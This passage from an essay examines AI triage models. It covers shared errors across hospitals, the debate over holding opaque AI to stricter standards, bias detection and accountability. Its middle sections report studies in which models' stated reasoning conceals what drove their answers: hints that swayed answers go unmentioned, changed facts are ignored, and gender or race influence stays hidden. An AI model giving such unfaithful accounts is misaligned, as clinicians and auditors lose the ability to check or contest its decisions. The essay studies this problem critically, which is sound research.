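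One proposal is to reject a model if shared errors exceed a limit set in advance, such as 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. A hospital would need a great many cases to apply a limit that tight, because a model passes only if the whole confidence interval falls below the limit. At these error rates, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their data or accept a looser limit.

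The order in which the clinician and the model answer also affects how much their diagnoses overlap. In a sample of 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A hospital that tests the model alone could therefore find little overlap, then create more by showing the model the clinician's opinion.

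To compare shared models with current practice, researchers also need several clinicians to judge the same cases. The invented figures below are for 1,000 emergencies, each assessed at three hospitals:

| Who rates the patients | Average miss rate | Emergencies missed at all three hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A different nurse at each hospital | 5% | 0.7% |
| A different model at each hospital | 4% | 1.5% |
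| The same model at every hospital | 4% | 4% |

Both arrangements with models have a lower average miss rate than the nurses but more shared failures. Which comparison should decide depends on how many patients would go on to the other two hospitals if the first one missed their illness. If 10% would, the nurses leave 4.6% of emergencies unrecognised and the shared model leaves 4%. If 50% would, the nurses leave 2.9% and the shared model still leaves 4%. The nurses do better than the shared model once more than about 23% of patients would go on. If each hospital uses a different model, that threshold rises to about 56%.

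Hospitals that use the same model share its worst weakness, which an overall miss rate can hide. Suppose a model misses 4% of emergencies overall but 60% of heart attacks in women whose only symptom is nausea. Nurses might miss 40% of those heart attacks on average, with some hospitals doing much better than others. A report should therefore give the miss rate for each important kind of case and patient, as well as the range among hospitals.

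A single hospital has little reason to collect these figures, since it benefits from a more accurate model whatever its neighbours use. It also can't see from its own records that other hospitals are missing the same patients. A regulator or a national health service can find this out by requiring hospitals to test their models on a common set of cases and report the result for each case.

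## Whether opaque models should meet a stricter standard than people

Critics argue that a language model should have to do better than a person because its errors are harder to foresee, harder for a patient to contest and harder to hold anyone responsible for. A doctor can ask a nurse why she put a man with chest pain at triage level 4. If she answers that she didn't know he had diabetes, the hospital can correct his rating and change the form so that it shows nurses whether a patient has diabetes. A language model produces its rating through billions of calculations that nobody can follow as a line of reasoning.

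A stricter standard could require models to explain their decisions more fully than people do, or to make fewer errors. Most of the philosophical debate is about explanations. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that the committee was willing to give up some accuracy for this in fields such as medicine. If an opaque system missed 5% of emergencies and a transparent one missed 7%, a hospital that followed the committee would miss 20 more emergencies in every 1,000.

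### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues object that nobody asks this much of people. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but cannot describe the mental process that weighted them. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, even though that view may rest on little more than an impression. People are also often wrong about their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards.

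Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims. Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice, and describing her brain cells would add nothing useful. They want the same kind of explanation from machines, including which factors counted and what would have changed the result. For example, a car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

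People may worry more about opaque machines because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest this explanation in research that Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society.

Zerilli and colleagues also answer the objection that an algorithm affects more people than one official does. They accept that higher stakes call for more transparency, but say this applies equally to a president who sends troops abroad. They answer the objection that nobody can punish an algorithm by arguing that punishment exists to counter bad human motives, which algorithms lack.

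That second reply overlooks that punishment also settles who must answer to the injured patient and gives somebody a reason to prevent the next error. A triage model has no motives, but the company that sells it or the hospital that buys it may be tempted to save money on testing.

Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception. They think a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little reason to adopt a system that was no better.

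### Why a design can need its own explanation

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, to defend the double standard. The crash killed 189 people. Software that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct the climb. This description is accurate but useless to an investigator, who needs to know that the design let a single faulty sensor bring down an aircraft.

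People also have a design, in a sense, and doctors sometimes explain behaviour by a neurological disorder instead of a motive. But people can examine and change software far more easily than they can a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, so algorithms should be more transparent by default. They accept exceptions, for instance when requiring transparency would block a valuable but opaque system.

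They also argue that some algorithms have no reasons that anyone could state. A program that recognises dogs in photographs may combine pixel colours arithmetically in a way that matches no human concept. A second program can produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody can check whether that explanation captures what the first program computed.

The Boeing argument applies only partly to language models. A developer can read every number inside a model and still be unable to tell which ones made it underrate an asthma attack. But a medical chatbot also has parts that engineers design in the ordinary way, such as its instructions and the rule that displays a crisis helpline. If one of these parts fails, the developer should be able to explain the fault as an aircraft maker would.

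A language model can write out reasons for any answer. Those reasons help explain the answer, and so weaken the argument about missing reasons, only if they are faithful, meaning they reflect what actually produced the answer.

### When the explanation names the danger

In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, some of ChatGPT Health's answers named a danger in the explanation but still advised waiting. For the asthma patient, one explanation described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not ventilating well, but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that he was still speaking in full sentences. Some answers about diabetic ketoacidosis identified the condition but called it "early" or "mild" and recommended care outside hospital.

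Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) presented this as a mismatch between reasoning and advice. But the asthma explanation contained an argument for waiting, which the panel would call a bad one. A doctor reading it could see the raised carbon dioxide, reject the reassurance and send the patient to hospital. Written reasons can therefore help someone contest a decision even if those reasons didn't cause it. They help a patient much less, because he may not know that being able to speak in full sentences is weak reassurance.

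These answers don't show whether the stated reasons produced the advice. An experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using an asthma case of their own, suggests that advice can depend on things no medical explanation would mention. They gave five models the same facts and changed only the form of the answer, with 25 runs of each:

| Model | Emergency care recommended, answering by letter | Emergency care recommended, answering in prose |
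|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The effect was specific to this case, since prose answers did no better on the original study's vignettes. But a GPT-5.2 answer that chose "see a doctor within 48 hours" and cited only the patient's symptoms would have left out a factor that made a large difference.

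Newer models still sometimes recognise a danger without advising the right response. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 identified every warning sign in 44 of 50 answers about high-risk breathing problems and gave acceptable triage advice in 42. Between two and eight answers therefore identified every sign without giving acceptable advice. The exact number is unknown because the published totals don't show which answers did both.

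### Controlled tests of stated reasons

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons three models gave for their answers to 100 medical exam questions drove those answers. The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which is still current.

In one experiment, each model answered a question in up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

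Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that many of the stated steps did not matter, but several steps may each have contributed enough that losing one made no difference. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. A good doctor missing any one of those clues would probably give the same diagnosis, even if all of them had contributed to it. The researchers recommend removing several clues at once, which would be a better test.

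Their experiment with hints is much more convincing. They added a line saying that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. It might be reasonable for a model to trust a hint from the person asking, but an explanation that gives only medical reasons hides what changed the answer. In a hospital, the hint could be a referral letter saying that the patient is probably just anxious.

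The problem is worse in some models than in others. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. One model scored 81.0% by one method and 71.9% by another.

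Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed medical facts in the questions they gave to language models. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic" in one question, a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes neither changed the answer nor appeared in the reasoning. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the altered questions they checked, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. The evidence of unfaithfulness is that the reasoning ignored the new fact. Most of these models were small, so the 72.9% figure is weak evidence about the best current ones.

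When checking a model for bias, the omissions in its explanations matter most. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three decision tasks and found factors, including gender and race in hiring, that affected decisions without appearing in the written reasoning. The researchers found these factors with counterfactual tests and would have missed them by reading the explanations alone.

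### Algorithms as detectors of discrimination

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein accept that algorithms are opaque in an important sense, since reading the code doesn't reveal what a program will do. But they argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove.

When a person makes the decision, an investigator has little evidence of why. An employer accused of rejecting women may lie about his reasons or not know them. Statistics often can't reveal them either. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications might have mattered, there may be no man and woman similar enough to compare.

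The investigator can change an applicant's sex and run the algorithm again. She can also examine how people built the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores applicants from the training procedure that produced it. The training procedure needs a precise objective, so a police force that wants "good officers" has to decide whether that means officers who make many arrests or officers who get on well with residents. A court can ask whether that choice was reasonable. The health-care algorithm's developers made the same kind of choice when they used spending to measure sickness.

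The argument depends on rules that require developers to store the training data, the objective and the program itself, and to let investigators use them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) also say in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that algorithms, as people apply them today, can increase the risk of discrimination.

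The contrast with people is slightly exaggerated. Researchers can give different versions of a patient's case to different nurses in a large group, although a nurse who saw both versions would notice. They can also compare real decisions about similar people. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure unjustified gaps between groups, such as an employer favouring one group over equally qualified members of another. The method works for both human and machine decisions and doesn't require proof of intent.

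### How far the argument carries over to language models

Kleinberg and colleagues were writing about systems that predict one outcome from a table of past cases. A general-purpose language model that rates patients differs in several ways:

| What an investigator needs | Hiring algorithm | Language model used for triage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to altered cases | Change one entry and run it again | Change a few words and run it many times |
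| A stated objective | One chosen outcome, such as arrests | None specific to triage |
| The training data | A table of past employees | A vast body of text, usually not public |
| The same system later | A stored copy | Often available only from the provider, if at all |

Testing with altered cases works well on models too. The audits of triage models rely on it, and they have found bias in some models and almost none in others. But these tests can miss some biases. Young and Matthews cite research in which other details in a patient's notes triggered bias after the researchers had removed the explicit demographic information. An investigator who changes only the word "female" may leave those details in place.

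Examining the objective works poorly for language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. This training doesn't specify whether a good triage rating is one that matches nurses' ratings, prevents deaths or keeps the queue moving. A hospital can write an aim into the prompt, but the prompt doesn't determine the answer. For example, an instruction to ignore demographics barely reduced DeepSeek's bias. Examining the objective is more useful when a model is trained only for triage. The researchers in Bordeaux knew that their model had learned to copy nurses' ratings, so they had a likely source for its bias.

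Storing a copy of the model is the easiest gap to close, but outsiders often can't do it. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to fixed systems that investigators can inspect, and say the law might need to require companies to store fast-changing ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues used ChatGPT Health's public website, could not control the model's randomness, and warned that updates might change its behaviour. They published every prompt and response, so anyone can check what the answers were. But if OpenAI has since changed the model, a patient who received bad advice in January can't show what advice someone of another race would have received then. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep an exact copy.

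The argument applies least well to military crises. Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind repeated human decisions with enough past outcomes to learn from, and nuclear crises provide almost no such outcomes.

### Opacity and unpredictability

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill argues that both sides of the double-standard debate give too much weight to opacity. He grants that people may be as opaque as AI, but argues that the hidden processes in people are stable, similar between people and familiar from long experience, while those in AI vary between systems and change quickly. AI might therefore produce harms that no person would, including new and better-hidden forms of racism. Hill sees no double standard in distrusting AI for this reason, because he would also distrust a new kind of human who was equally unfamiliar.

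Nurses are less uniform than Hill's argument suggests, since under-triage was three times as common in the worst Californian department as in the best. Even so, he distinguishes opacity of mechanism, where nobody can explain how a system gets from a case to an answer, from unpredictability of behaviour, where nobody can say in advance what the answer will be. The rest of the debate tends to blur the two. A completely opaque model could still be predictable if it missed 4% of heart attacks every year, always of the same kind, and a simple published rule could be hard to predict if it depended on a faulty thermometer.

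Repeated testing can reduce unpredictability, but it leaves the model's mechanism opaque. How much it helps depends on whether researchers run one case many times, which measures noise, or run many different cases, which shows where the model fails.

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner shows why both are necessary. Ramaswamy and colleagues eventually tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variations. The banner appeared for only four of them, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. A tester who used only one of those ten would have seen consistent behaviour without learning when the banner does appear. The banner was also missing for five of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind, which few people would have predicted.

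In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, removing almost all of a model's randomness made its answers to Japanese vignettes more reproducible, but the model still underrated urgent cases.

Testing a model on varied cases puts an upper limit on its likely failure rate. A model that fails on 1% of cases would pass 300 different cases without a failure only about 5% of the time, so passing all 300 is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. This evidence applies only to cases like those tested and to the version tested, so the hospital has to test again after an update.

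This suggests holding models to a stricter standard of evidence, but not necessarily to a lower error rate. Suppose years of records show that a hospital's nurses miss 5% of emergencies, and a model misses 8 of 200 test cases, or 4%. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so the model could easily be worse than the nurses. If it misses 80 of 2,000, the interval runs from 3.2% to just under 5%, and the hospital can be fairly confident that the model is better. A hospital should ask for the same evidence from a new triage scale with no track record, so waiting for the larger test isn't a double standard.

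Defenders of a stricter error rate can reply that nobody can test for a failure they haven't imagined. Experience gives some idea of the mistakes a tired nurse makes, but few people would have expected normal blood test results to make a model stop offering a suicide helpline. A safety margin, such as requiring the model to miss no more than 3%, offers some protection against such surprises. Having a nurse check the rating also helps, and may catch an absurd error that no margin would have prevented.

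### Contesting a decision and finding who is responsible

A patient who thinks her rating is wrong needs to know what would change it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether medical models can name the smallest plausible change to a case that would alter their answer, and treats this as a separate ability from answering correctly. If a model's explanation is that a heart rate above 100 would have put the patient at level 2, hospital staff can check this directly by entering 105 and running the case again. They can't check a nurse's explanation of her own decision nearly as well, because she would remember it when rating the changed case.

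Each party should be responsible for what it can change. The provider controls the model and its updates, so it should announce changes and keep old versions available for investigations. The hospital controls the prompt and decides whether a nurse can overrule the rating, so it should record the prompt, the model version and every answer. If neither keeps these records, an injured patient may be unable to show whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt or the nurse who accepted the rating.

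Companies offer consumer chatbots directly to patients, without a hospital in between. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA loosened its oversight of some AI-enabled products the day before ChatGPT Health launched, but did not directly address consumer health chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such chatbots may need safety testing before release, as medical devices do.
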